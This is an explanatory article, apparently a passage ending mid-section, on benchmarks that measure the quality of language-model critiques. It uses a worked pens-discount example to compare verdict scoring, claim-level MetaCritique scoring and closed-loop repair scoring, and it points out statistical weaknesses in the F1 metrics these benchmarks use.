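# Benchmarks that measure the quality of language-model critiques

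## What a critique benchmark has to measure

A critique benchmark tests how well a language model can criticise a piece of work. The model receives an existing answer, such as a solution to a maths problem, a summary of an article or a computer program, and writes comments on it. The benchmark's designers need a way to score those comments, whereas most tests of language models score the answers that the models give.

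A response is the piece of work being critiqued. A critique describes what is wrong or right with the response and, often, how to fix it. The critic is the model that writes the critique, and the corrector is the model that revises the response after reading it. One model can do both jobs. A model can critique its own response (self-critique) or another model's (cross-critique). Most critiques also contain a verdict, which is the critic's judgement that the response is correct or incorrect, apart from any reasons for it.

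Researchers do not quite agree on what critique ability is. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines it as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". A critic could meet this definition and still be of little use to someone correcting the response. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines good feedback more broadly, as identifying flaws and offering suggestions that help correct them.

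### Who uses a critique

Much of the early work was on critiques meant to help human supervisors. Developers train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind of answer more likely. If the raters overlook an error, training rewards it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model at OpenAI to point out bugs in code to such raters. The models caught more of the planted bugs than the raters did, even though the raters reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example. Raters who started from the model's comments wrote more complete critiques than raters working alone, and included fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone. Research into ways to help people supervise models on work that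 people find hard to check is usually called scalable oversight.

The reader may also be another model, or the same one again. A program passes the critique to this model, the corrector, and prompts it for a better response. Developers also use critiques in training. A generative reward model writes a critique of two responses and picks the better one, and developers use that choice as the reward when they train another model.

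A false remark affects these users differently. The raters in the OpenAI study often deleted the critic's suggested comments, which took some time. A corrector may follow the bad advice. In reward modelling, only the final choice has to reach the model being trained, so a bad reason can go unread.

### One response, three critiques

A small example will serve for every method of scoring. Pens cost $3 each, with 20% off for ten or more. Ann buys 12 and pays with $50. How much change does she get? The response to be judged runs: 12 × 3 = 36; 20% of 36 is 7.20; the change is 50 − 7.20 = 42.80. The right answer is 21.20, because the pens cost 36 − 7.20 = 28.80. Three critics comment:

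- Critique A: "The answer is wrong, because 12×3 is 38."
- Critique B: "The answer is wrong. 7.20 is the discount, not the price. The price is 28.80."
- Critique C: "The answer is wrong. The mistake is in the last step."

All three verdicts are right, but only B explains the error. What separates the critiques is a matter of three different qualities.

One thing a critique benchmark has to measure is whether a critique finds the flaw. The response mistakes the discount for the price, and B identifies this error. C points to the right line but doesn't say what is wrong with it. A finds no flaw, because the multiplication it criticizes is correct.

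Another quality to measure is whether a critique says only true things. B and C pass because neither contains a false statement, and A fails. Truth alone is easy to achieve, though, since a critique that said only "the answer is wrong" would also pass.

The third quality is how much a critique helps a corrector fix the response. A corrector that trusted A would take 20% of 38, get 7.60, and answer 42.40, which is still wrong. With B, it would subtract 28.80 from 50 and get the right answer. With C, a capable corrector would look at the last step, see that 7.20 cannot be the price of twelve pens, and work out the rest, but a weak one might repeat the subtraction, find that 50 − 7.20 is indeed 42.80, and leave the response unchanged. This quality therefore depends on the corrector as well as the critique.

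McAleese and colleagues met the same difficulty in code review. It is hard to say whether a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim is better than one that raises two minor quibbles and contains no errors. Instead of giving each critique a single mark, their raters scored it from 1 to 7 on separate points: whether it covered all the clear and severe problems, whether it caught a particular bug specified beforehand, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. Longer critiques tended to do better on coverage but also to contain more invented bugs and nitpicks. A benchmark that rewards only finding flaws therefore encourages long critiques, despite the false claims and nitpicks they tend to add.

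Right verdicts with poor reasons are common outside toy examples. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that choose between two responses, and found flawed critiques behind 20 to 30% of the correct choices, and behind 44% for one small model. With only two possible choices, a model can be right by luck or for a bad reason. In one example, the model rightly prefers the first of two answers about the French Revolution because it is better organised, and says that both are factually correct, but according to the human critique the second contains historical errors. A critique was counted as flawed if another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found too little in common between it and a human critique of the same pair, so a critique could be counted as flawed even if it made a sound point that the human had not made. *RealCritic* (Tang,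 Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern when human graders judged critiques of single maths solutions. Of the critiques examined, 81.3% had the right verdict, but nearly a third of these (26.0% of all the critiques) were of low quality.

### Why a critique is harder to score than an answer

A program can check whether Ann's change is 21.20, but it cannot check B in the same way, because B is one of many good critiques of that response. "Take the discount off the 36 before you subtract from 50" would also work. So would "At 7.20 for twelve, each pen would cost 60 cents", which shares hardly a word with B but exposes the same mistake. Critiques of longer responses are even harder to check, because a longer response can have several faults and two competent critics may choose different ones.

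Critics also differ in how much they say. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) broke critiques of 100 flawed responses into their smallest self-sufficient claims, which they call atomic information units (AIUs). Human critiques contained 3.31 claims on average, and language-model critiques contained 8.10. These counts don't show which critiques were better, but they do show that benchmark designers can't expect two critiques of the same response to match sentence by sentence.

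Many methods for judging critiques depend on a reference critique, which the designers take as the standard and compare other critiques against. Wang and colleagues' test on 49 critiques that they had labelled themselves shows why. When asked directly whether a critique was good, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time. When it instead compared the main points of each critique with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 92%. For the much weaker GPT-4o mini, agreement rose from 27% to 73%. The sample is small, but both gains are large. A standard seems to help people too. McAleese and colleagues found that their raters agreed with each other more when they could see a description of the known bug.

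### From human judges to automatic scores

These benchmarks grew out of research on model-written critiques that began with human judges. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to summarise a text with respect to some topic and to criticise such summaries. They split the work into tasks that later benchmarks turned into scoring methods. A model had to give a verdict on whether an answer contained flaws, write a critique, judge whether a given critique pointed out a legitimate shortcoming (which the paper calls helpfulness), and rewrite the answer in light of the critique. In the paper's illustration, a summary gives a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, the critique corrects this to a video game, and the new summary mentions Minecraft.

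The main experiment tested whether the critiques helped people find faults. Labellers wrote down every fault they could find in a summary, some with eight model-written critiques on the screen. Those shown critiques found about 50% more faults, but they might have merely accepted bad suggestions. The researchers therefore had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Labellers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of the misleading summaries considered about the same share of all the critiques valid in both conditions (71% and 73%). These validity ratings are still opinions, whereas the detection rates are based on flaws recorded before any critic saw the summaries.

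Ordinary summaries had no such fact. Two labellers agreed on which critique was better only about 75% of the time, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. They also found that a model's ability to recognise a bad answer can differ from its ability to explain what is wrong with it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a summary for general readers, says that models generally discriminate better than they criticise. The claim in the paper is more limited, because the gap appeared for summaries and a logic puzzle but was reversed for addition and reading comprehension. A benchmark that scores a model's verdicts therefore may not measure the quality of its explanations.

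Human judgement of this sort is too slow and expensive for comparing dozens of critics on thousands of responses. Luo and colleagues therefore looked for a method that would ideally require no human annotation. They chose tasks with answer keys or program tests and checked the critic's verdict against those, so they assessed the analysis behind the verdict only "implicitly", in their own word. Other researchers had a model judge the text of the critique itself.

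### The measures

Precision and recall turn up in nearly every method, and they count different things in different places. For verdicts, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, give the usual definitions. Verdict precision is the share of responses flagged as wrong that really are wrong; verdict recall is the share of the wrong responses that the critic flags. Suppose that four responses out of ten are wrong, and that a critic flags five, including three of the four. Its precision is 3/5 and its recall 3/4. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean,

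F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a critic cannot make up for a very poor precision with a perfect recall.

Claim precision and claim recall apply the same idea to the claims within a single critique. In MetaCritique, the method of Sun and colleagues, claim precision is the share of a critique's claims that are true, and claim recall is the share of the reference critique's claims that the critique covers. If B is the reference, it makes three claims, which are that the answer is wrong, that 7.20 is the discount and not the price, and that the price is 28.80. Critique A makes two claims, one of them true, and covers one of the three, so its precision is 1/2, its recall 1/3 and its F1 0.40. C makes two true claims and covers the same reference claim, so its F1 is 0.50, close to A's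 even though A is misleading and C is only vague.

Some recent work uses the word precision differently, to mean how much of a critique matches a reference. *EnGRICH* (2026), which deals with critiques of paired responses, has GPT-5.5 draw up a checklist from human feedback and matches the critic's claims to it one to one. *CriticGen* (2026) likewise defines precision by whether the reference supports what the critic wrote. Under these definitions, a true remark that is missing from the reference counts against the critic just as a false one does. A and C would then tie at 0.40, unless the matcher gave C partial credit for mentioning the last step.

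When a method gives scores instead of counting, researchers often check the scores with a rank correlation. Spearman's version, which Lan and colleagues use, compares two orderings of the same items and ranges from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If people order the critiques B, C, A and an automatic scorer orders them B, A, C, the correlation is 0.5. Such a check is a meta-evaluation, which tests an evaluator against human judgement or outcomes.

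All these measures can be open-loop, which means they score the critique by itself. Tang and colleagues borrow the term from control theory and propose closed-loop scoring, which scores a critique by the correction that follows it. The repair rate is the share of wrong responses made right, and the damage rate is the share of right responses made wrong. Measuring damage is one reason a benchmark needs correct responses as well as faulty ones. The critic and the corrector can be different models. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), the model that wrote the response also revises it, and GPT-4 judges whether the new version is better. Closed-loop scores raise the question of uptake, or whether the corrector acts on the critique. A corrector that ignored critique A and redid the sum would arrive at 21.20, and critique A would get the credit.

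Every method relies on something its designers take as given, and the methods differ most in where they get it. The marks out of ten in the fourth row are relative to a reference critique, which Lan and colleagues fix at 8. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark for models that also take images, does the same.

| Way of scoring | Where the ground truth comes from | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| People rate the critique | The raters' own judgement | Saunders and colleagues; McAleese and colleagues |
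| Verdict against the known status of the response | Answer keys and program tests, in one case with GPT-4 and manual review | Luo and colleagues; Lin and colleagues |
| Claim by claim | A reference answer and a reference critique from GPT-4, or a checklist drawn from human feedback | Sun and colleagues; *EnGRICH* |
| Mark out of ten beside a reference critique | For *CriticEval*, a GPT-4 draft that human experts review and revise | Lan and colleagues; *MM-CRITIC* |
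| Correction that follows | The answer key for the task, or a model's preference where there is no key | Tang and colleagues; *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* |
| Planted or recorded errors | A note by the person who planted the error or first reported it | Saunders and colleagues; McAleese and colleagues |

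## Scoring the critic's verdict: the two CriticBenches

The verdict is the easiest part of a critique to score, because a program can check it against whether the response is known to be correct. Two unrelated benchmarks work this way, and both are called CriticBench. Luo and colleagues, at Google and UC San Diego, published theirs in October 2023. Lin and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, published theirs in February 2024. The two teams chose responses differently and used different formulas to score the verdicts.

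Critiques A, B and C of the sum about Ann's change would all get full marks for their verdicts on either benchmark. Neither benchmark would deduct marks for A's false claim about 12 × 3 or add any for B's explanation of the discount.

### How the Google team chose its items

Luo and colleagues took their questions from three existing test sets: GSM8K (school maths word problems), HumanEval (short Python programming tasks) and TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of a misconception). They had several sizes of PaLM-2, Google's language model of the time, answer each question 64 times, or 100 times for the programming tasks. This gave about 780,000 usable responses. A program labelled each response correct or incorrect using the answer key or, for the programming tasks, unit tests, which check a function's output on a handful of inputs.

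Most of this pool was of little use for testing critics, because even a mediocre critic can spot a blatant mistake. The researchers first cut it to about 15,000 by keeping one right and one wrong response for each question and each PaLM-2 model. They wanted the wrong response to be convincing. For maths and multiple-choice questions, they picked a response that ended in the model's most common wrong answer. If 50 of 100 responses gave the right answer, 40 gave y and 10 gave z, the wrong response came from the 40. For code, they picked from the faulty programs that passed the most tests. They also favoured longer responses, reasoning that these are less likely to be right by accident and that their mistakes are harder to spot. They left out responses from the two smallest models because the quality was too poor.

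The last filter applied to the questions. For each one the researchers computed a correctness rate,

CR = (responses with the right answer) / (responses with the most common wrong answer),

which is 50/40 = 1.25 in the example above. A very high rate means that the question is easy for the model. A rate near zero means that it is too hard, or that the answer key is wrong. Near 1, the model wavers between the right answer and one particular wrong one, and these are the questions that the researchers wanted. For GSM8K they kept rates from 2^−1.5 to 2^0.5, or about 0.35 to 1.41. For TruthfulQA they raised the upper limit to about 2.83, to end up with roughly a thousand items from each source.

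Code needed a different rule because programs that do the same thing seldom match character for character, so the researchers couldn't tally them like numerical answers. They instead used the ratio of correct to incorrect programs and dropped only the easy questions, those with a ratio above 1. HumanEval has just 164 tasks, and removing the hard ones as well would have left too few. The code items are therefore probably harder than the others.

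In one item that fits the filter, Heather buys two packs of four razors at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. The response charges her for both packs and arrives at 75 cents a razor, when the right answer is 25. The item's correctness rate is 0.93, which means the largest PaLM-2 model produced the right answer slightly less often than its most common wrong answer. When the researchers used the same model as the critic, its critique noted that the second pack was free and correctly judged the response to be wrong.

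The finished benchmark has 3,234 responses, exactly half of them wrong. The critic sees a few worked examples, writes an analysis and gives its verdict. The score is accuracy, averaged over eight runs. A critic that always gives the same verdict therefore scores 50%, as does one that guesses.

Luo and colleagues found that medium-sized and smaller pretrained models did about as well as guessing on the maths and TruthfulQA items. The largest PaLM-2 did clearly better, but even it scored only 54.14% on code. In self-critique, accuracy rose with model size on maths but stayed near chance at every size on TruthfulQA. The researchers suggest that a wrong maths answer usually comes from a slip that a model can catch on a second look, whereas a misconception leads a model both to give a wrong answer and to approve it.

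"Moderate difficulty" here means moderate for PaLM-2 in 2023, and most of the items might be easy for a much stronger model. Checking this would require the data, but in their comparison of critique benchmarks, Tang and colleagues list this one as having no public release.

### Fifteen datasets and three rounds of labelling

Lin and colleagues aimed for breadth, drawing on 15 datasets in five domains: mathematics, commonsense questions, symbolic reasoning (such as working out dates), code, and what they call algorithmic tasks, such as counting the objects in a list. Eight models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna families wrote the responses. The researchers removed responses without any valid reasoning, including one that repeated the same subtraction over and over, and sampled the rest at random. They didn't filter for difficulty or balance the numbers of right and wrong responses. The final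 set has 3,825 responses, of which 51.63% are wrong.

They put more work into the labels than the Google team did. A program first matched each response against the answer key or ran the tests. GPT-4 then judged the response as well, and where the two disagreed a person decided. Three of their examples show what this caught:

- A response about two machines making yo-yos ends "The answer is C) 120". Option C is the right letter, but it stands for 36 minutes, and the reasoning is nonsense. The program had passed it, and the reviewer marked it wrong.
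- A Python function should keep the words whose length is a prime number. The response checks only for lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 7, so it would lose a word of 11 letters. It passes every test, and the reviewer marked it wrong.
- A response names "Polk County" where the key has only "polk". The program had failed it, and the reviewer marked it right.

The Python function also shows a risk in the Google benchmark, since both benchmarks draw on HumanEval. Luo and colleagues label code by its unit tests alone, so a faulty program that passes the tests counts as correct, and a critic that spots the fault is marked wrong.

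GPT-4's part in the labelling creates a different problem, because GPT-4 is also one of the critics under test. If the program and GPT-4 make the same mistake about a response, no person checks it, so the wrong label stays and GPT-4 can later earn credit for repeating its error. The published figures don't show how often this happened. It probably explains little of GPT-4's large lead, but it does bias the comparison in GPT-4's favour.

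### The scores from 2024

Lin and colleagues score a critic's verdicts by the F1 of their precision and recall, with wrong responses as the positive class. Random guessing gives a precision of 0.5163, because 51.63% of the responses are wrong, and a recall of 0.5. The resulting F1 is 50.80 on a scale of 100, the baseline they report.

They tested 17 models, most of them under more than one prompt. The first kind of prompt asked only for a verdict, the second asked for an analysis and a verdict, and the third added worked examples (a few-shot prompt, in the jargon). These are some of the results:

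| Critic | Verdict only | Analysis and verdict | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.62 | 78.75 | 86.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.94 | 51.44 | 59.88 |
| LLaMA-2-70b chat | 67.64 | 53.20 | 59.92 |
| Mixtral-8×7b instruct | 33.36 | 43.34 | 53.67 |
| Vicuna-13b | 40.99 | 11.84 | 46.05 |

These models date from around 2023, and newer ones have long since replaced them. The numbers are now useful mainly for understanding the method.

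GPT-3.5's critique score varied by more than 18 points depending on the prompt. Its best score, second to GPT-4's, came from the verdict-only prompt, which asked for no analysis, so the score reflects hardly any actual critique. With worked examples, GPT-3.5 was level with LLaMA-2-70b chat and behind Mistral's Mixtral-8×7b base model, which scored 63.98.

Vicuna-13b's results are stranger, since asking it for an analysis cut its F1 score from 40.99 to 11.84. Lin and colleagues report that it flagged 22.04% of the responses as wrong without the analysis and 4.8% with it, and they attribute the inconsistency to a lack of training on critique. These shares and the F1 scores imply a precision of about 69% under the first prompt and 70% under the second, so Vicuna's objections were about equally accurate under both. The F1 scores alone don't show that the drop came from recall, which fell from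 about 29% to 6% because Vicuna objected much less often.

Some of the broader findings are less sensitive to the prompt. Models that were better at solving the problems were generally better at judging other models' responses. Critics also judged weak models' responses more accurately, possibly because the errors were more obvious. The Google team had noticed the same pattern. When judging a stronger model's responses, a few weaker critics came close to or beat the score that the stronger model got judging itself.

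### A critic that always says "wrong"

F1 has a more basic weakness. Imagine a critic that never reads the response and always says "wrong". Its recall is perfect, because it flags every wrong response. Its precision is 0.5163, the share of responses that are wrong. So

F1 = 2 × 0.5163 × 1 / (0.5163 + 1) = 0.681,

or 68.1 out of 100. With worked examples, only GPT-4 did better than that. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did, the latter by less than two points.

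More generally, if a share p of the responses is wrong and a critic flags a share q of all responses at random, its precision is p, its recall is q, and its F1 is 2pq/(p + q), which rises with q. At q = 0.5 the F1 is 50.80, the random-guessing score, and at q = 0.71 it is about 59.8, almost the same as GPT-3.5's score with worked examples. GPT-3.5 was presumably not flagging at random, but its F1 alone doesn't show that. Beating the random-guessing baseline, which Lin and colleagues treat as a sign of some critique ability, shows very little unless the reader also knows how often the critic flags responses.

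The weakness also distorts comparisons between domains, because the share of wrong responses varies widely between them. The shares in the table below come from the accuracy Lin and colleagues report for the original responses, and the always-"wrong" scores are calculated with the formula. The GPT scores are for prompts with worked examples.

| Domain | Responses | Share wrong | Guessing | Always "wrong" | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
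|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,304 | 66.5% | 57.1 | 79.9 | 62.0 | 92.6 |
| Commonsense | 1,129 | 44.0% | 46.8 | 61.1 | 50.2 | 71.6 |
| Symbolic | 646 | 34.5% | 40.8 | 51.3 | 64.5 | 90.8 |
| Code | 464 | 62.9% | 55.7 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 91.4 |
| Algorithmic | 282 | 34.0% | 40.5 | 50.8 | 46.2 | 63.5 |
| All | 3,825 | 51.6% | 50.8 | 68.1 | 59.9 | 86.0 |

GPT-3.5 does poorly in mathematics (62.0) and fairly well in symbolic reasoning (64.5), even though the two scores are similar. The critic that always answers "wrong" beats it by 18 points in mathematics but loses to it by 13 in symbolic reasoning.

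Lin and colleagues conclude that models are bad at critiquing tasks that depend on attention to detail, and their main example is the algorithmic tasks. The metric partly explains the low scores on these tasks, since fewer of the responses are wrong and a critic that flags the same share of responses therefore scores lower. But it can't fully explain them, because the average score was 26.8, well below random guessing, which suggests that most critics missed most of the errors. GPT-3.5 could solve 90% of these problems itself and still scored lower than a critic that always says "wrong".

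### Counting right and wrong responses separately

The remedy is to measure accuracy separately on the right responses and on the wrong ones, and then take the harmonic mean of the two. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, used this score for a small model that they trained to criticise each step of its own maths solutions as it goes. They followed ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark of errors in mathematical reasoning. If a is the share of right responses that the critic accepts and b is the share of wrong ones that it rejects, then

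balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

Here b is verdict recall, but a replaces precision. A critic that always says "wrong" accepts no right responses, so a = 0 and its score is zero. A critic that always says "correct" also scores zero. One that flags a share q of the responses at random gets 2q(1 − q), which is at most 0.5 (a score of 50), whatever share of the responses is wrong. So on a large enough sample, a score of 60 shows that the critic can tell right from wrong to some degree.

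Xu and colleagues needed such a score because their model at first approved nearly every answer. After an initial round of training on critiques written by GPT-5, they tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, with several attempts at each. Among the attempts that ended in a readable verdict, the model accepted 2,907 of 2,932 right answers and caught 18 of 242 wrong ones. Its accuracy was 92.2%, slightly below the 92.4% it would have scored by approving every answer, and its balanced F1 was 13.8%. The researchers then added a reward for correct verdicts to the training. Averaged over five maths tests, the share of wrong answers the model caught rose from 11.4% to 42.6%, while the share of right answers it accepted fell from 98.8% to 89.8%. Balanced F1 rose from 20.0% to 56.1%.

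The early version would also have scored poorly on the F1 that Lin and colleagues use. Its F1 on the MATH-500 counts is about 13, because a critic that rarely objects has low recall. However, F1 does not penalize the opposite habit of objecting to everything.

Balanced F1 still depends on how readily a critic objects. Vicuna-13b's figures convert to about 44 under the verdict-only prompt and 12 under the prompt that asked for an analysis, so its score would have fallen just as sharply under the new formula. Publishing a and b next to the combined score, as Xu and colleagues do, is safer. The Google benchmark avoids the worst of this problem by using equal numbers of right and wrong responses, so a critic that flags at random gets 50% accuracy however often it flags.

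### Right verdicts with poor critiques

Critiques A and B have the same verdict, so any formula that combines only verdicts will score them the same. This matters more in practice the more often critics reach the right verdict with a bad analysis. Tang and colleagues checked critiques from the Tsinghua benchmark by hand to see how often that happens, as part of their argument for a benchmark that scores the correction instead.

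They used 100 problems from the MATH portion and kept the original code and prompts, but their critic was a newer model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Graduate students in science and technical subjects read each problem, the reference solution, the response and the critique. They then answered one true-or-false question, which depended on the case:

- If the response was wrong and the verdict was "wrong", the critique was low-quality if it failed to identify the true error.
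- If the response was right and the verdict was "correct", it was low-quality if it claimed to find an error in some step.
- If the verdict was mistaken, it was low-quality only if its analysis contradicted the verdict, for example by confirming every step of a solution and then calling it wrong.

The full results, as percentages of all the critiques, were these:

| | Verdict right | Verdict mistaken | Total |
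|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3 | 14.6 | 69.9 |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0 | 4.1 | 30.1 |
| Total | 81.3 | 18.7 | 100.0 |

Verdict scoring gives credit to every critique in the first column, although 32% of them (26.0/81.3) were poor. Oddly, the verdict was right more often for low-quality critiques (26.0/30.1, or 86%) than for high-quality ones (55.3/69.9, or 79%). Taken at face value, this would make a right verdict weak evidence that the critique is bad.

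Tang and colleagues summarise the result differently, writing that about 30% of low-quality critiques pass as high-quality, but the figure in their own table is 86%. They may have meant that 30.1% of all critiques were low-quality, or that 32% of credited critiques were. Either would be a fair criticism of the benchmark.

The gap between 86% and 79% deserves little weight because it depends on the lenient rule for mistaken verdicts. Under that rule, a critique can invent an error in a correct solution, call the solution wrong, and still count as high-quality because it is consistent. Most people would call that a bad critique. If every critique with a mistaken verdict counts as low-quality, the low-quality share rises from 30.1% to 44.7%. Verdict scoring then never rejects a good critique, but it gives credit to 58% of the bad ones (26.0/44.7) because their verdicts were right. The 32% stays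 the same under either rule because it involves only critiques with right verdicts.

It is still a rough estimate. The percentages can't come from a sample of 100 critiques, because they would then be whole numbers. The smallest sample that fits all of them is 123 critiques, with 100 right verdicts, 32 of which came with poor critiques. If that was the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 41%. Tang and colleagues don't say how many students took part or how often two students agreed about the same critique. They also tested only one critic on one kind of problem, and a critic that reasons better might give fewer poor critiques alongside its right verdicts.

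Even the low end of that range is a problem for Luo and colleagues' argument for ignoring the analysis. They cite earlier research in which models that reasoned well also tended to reach the right final answer, and infer that verdict accuracy can stand in for the quality of the analysis. But that research was about solving problems, where bad reasoning seldom produces the right number, whereas a two-way verdict is easy to get right by luck. A critic can also ignore the response's reasoning, solve the problem itself and compare the answers. For Ann's change, it would get 21.20, see 42.80 in the response, and correctly give the verdict "wrong" without finding the mistake about the discount.

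Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict is a crude measure but give reasons for using it. They think it unrealistic to write down every criterion in advance, because detailed marking schemes suit particular tasks, and what people value in a critique varies between tasks and may change over time. Somebody would also have to check the marks, but reliable human annotators are expensive, and GPT-4 makes errors, has biases and can't fairly judge its own critiques. They also argue that judging whether the reasoning and its result contain an error matters most in reasoning tasks. They call for finer measures in future work.

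Their claim about what matters most holds for some uses of a critic and fails for others. A person or model that has to repair a response needs to know where the error is. But some systems need only the verdict, and Luo and colleagues built one. Their model answers a maths question 64 times, judges its own answers when they disagree too much, discards the ones it judges wrong, and takes a majority vote among the rest. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy over a plain majority vote from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM-2 and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4. The procedure doesn't use the analysis, so a verdict score is the right test for a critic in that job.

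## Scoring a critique claim by claim: MetaCritique

MetaCritique, which Sun and colleagues published in January 2024, scores the reasons in a critique, so unlike a verdict score, it can distinguish critiques A and B of the pens problem. The score depends on how many of a critique's claims are true and how much of a reference critique they cover. GPT-4 carries out every step, including writing the reference critique.

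### How the method works

GPT-4 first writes a reference answer to the question. A separate prompt then gives it the question and the response being critiqued, and it writes a reference critique. Sun and colleagues use GPT-4 because human-written references take a lot of effort and seldom exist.

GPT-4 then splits the reference critique and the critique under test into atomic information units, called "claims" in the prompts to avoid confusing the model. One worked example in the prompt is a critique of a response in which bread is sweetened with a dusting of flour. The critique splits into four claims: the response contradicts the common-sense fact that flour isn't sweet, flour on the bread wouldn't sweeten it, the correct answer is powdered sugar, and sugar is sweet.

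Finally, GPT-4 judges the claims one at a time, writing out its reasoning before each label. For precision, it sees the question, the response, the reference answer and one claim from the critique under test, and decides whether the claim is true. It is instructed to trust the question completely, to treat the reference answer as fairly reliable but fallible, and to trust the response least. For recall, it sees the critique under test and one claim from the reference critique, and decides whether the critique states or implies that claim. The critique's claim precision, claim recall and F1 are calculated from these labels.

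GPT-4 judges precision without the reference critique, so a true remark that the reference lacks doesn't lower a critic's precision, but it doesn't raise recall either.

On the pens problem, with critique B as the reference, A's F1 is 0.40, C's is 0.50 and B's is 1.00. B's recall is automatically perfect because B is compared with itself. The order B, C, A is sensible, but A and C cover only one reference claim, "the answer is wrong", so all of their recall comes from the verdict.

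### Checking the scores against people

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions with flawed responses from Shepherd, an earlier collection of critiques. The questions came from 16 public datasets and covered question answering, reasoning, summarisation and entailment (whether one statement follows from another). They left out tasks such as code generation, where finding errors takes special tools. Each response had one human-written critique from Shepherd, and they added two by models picked at random from a pool that included GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, for a total of 300 critiques. Because every response was flawed, the test does not measure how the method treats critiques of correct work.

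Two postgraduate students labelled each claim as true or false and each reference claim as covered or not, and a third reviewed the labels and settled disagreements. The researchers computed gold precision, recall and F1 scores from these labels. People also rated GPT-4's preparatory work from 1 to 7. The reference answers averaged 6.51, the reference critiques 6.56, and the splitting into claims between 6.57 and 6.79.

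GPT-4 labelled the claims about as accurately as a person. Another postgraduate, who hadn't worked on the gold labels, did the same task on a random sample of 100 claims:

| Labeller | Precision, human-written critiques | Precision, model-written critiques | Recall, human-written critiques | Recall, model-written critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate | 90.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 88.0% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
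| GPT-4 without the reference answer | 86.4% | 81.5% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.9% | 77.3% | 80.6% | 81.4% |

With 100 claims, the postgraduate's figures are uncertain by six or seven points either way, so the table doesn't show which of the two is better. It does show that the reference answer helps, especially with model-written critiques, where GPT-4's accuracy fell by more than six points without it.

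GPT-4's F1 scores for whole critiques had a Spearman correlation with the gold scores of 0.899 on model-written critiques and 0.836 on human-written ones. When GPT-4 instead read each critique and rated it directly from 1 to 7, the correlations were only 0.379 and 0.503. Sun and colleagues conclude that their method is much more reliable than asking GPT-4 for a rating.

### How much of the agreement is built in

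That conclusion is too strong, because the gold scores come from annotators labeling individual claims, not from their opinions of the critiques. Labeling was the only step in which they replaced GPT-4. They used the same reference answers, reference critiques and lists of claims as the automatic method, all written by GPT-4. If GPT-4's reference critique missed the main error in a response, a critique that found it would lose recall in both the gold and automatic scores, and the two would still agree.

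The correlation of 0.899 therefore follows largely from the accuracy figures. If two labellers agree on nearly nine claims in ten from the same list, the fractions computed from their labels will usually be close. Open-source models from the WizardLM family got only 72% of the precision labels and 74% of the recall labels right on model-written critiques, yet their F1 scores still had a correlation of 0.690 with the gold scores. Sun and colleagues take this as further evidence that their framework beats simple GPT-4 scoring, but the shared references and lists would also help a poor labeller reach a respectable correlation.

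On human-written critiques, agreement with the gold scores depends almost entirely on the reference critique. GPT-4's recall alone correlated with the gold F1 at 0.837, as well as the full method did, while its precision correlated at only 0.283. The researchers explain that people make few factual mistakes, so their precision scores cluster near the top. The scores of human critiques therefore differ mostly by how much each critique overlaps with what GPT-4 would have said.

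When GPT-4 rated critiques directly, it had neither a reference answer nor a reference critique. Its scale gave a critique at most 3 if the verdict was wrong and at least 4 if it was right. Critique A would probably get a 5, the mark for a critique that correctly calls the response wrong but misses the important errors. GPT-4 was thus answering a different question with less information, so a low correlation with the gold scores doesn't show that it answered badly.

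An example from the paper shows the difference. Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and the task is to identify which one. The response picks Kevin, but the right answer is Nick. Vicuna-33B's critique first calls the answer correct, then asks for a clearer justification. Five of its seven claims count as true, including that Nick is injured and that the explanation should be more concise. It is also credited with covering two of the five reference claims, so its precision is 5/7 and its recall 2/5. The paper prints an F1 of 10/39, but its formula gives 20/39, or 0.51. That is slightly higher than critique C's score and not far below the average gold F1 of 0.58. On the direct scale the critique would get a 2 because it approves a wrong answer, and most readers would probably agree with that score.

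A fairer comparison would give the direct rater the same references, or test both methods against something that doesn't depend on those references, such as people's overall ranking of the critiques. Sun and colleagues ran one test of the second kind, in which GPT-4 revised the responses and higher-scoring critiques tended to lead to better revisions. The gold scores support the narrower claim that GPT-4 can replace people in checking claims once someone has settled the references and the list.

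### Good points that the reference lacks

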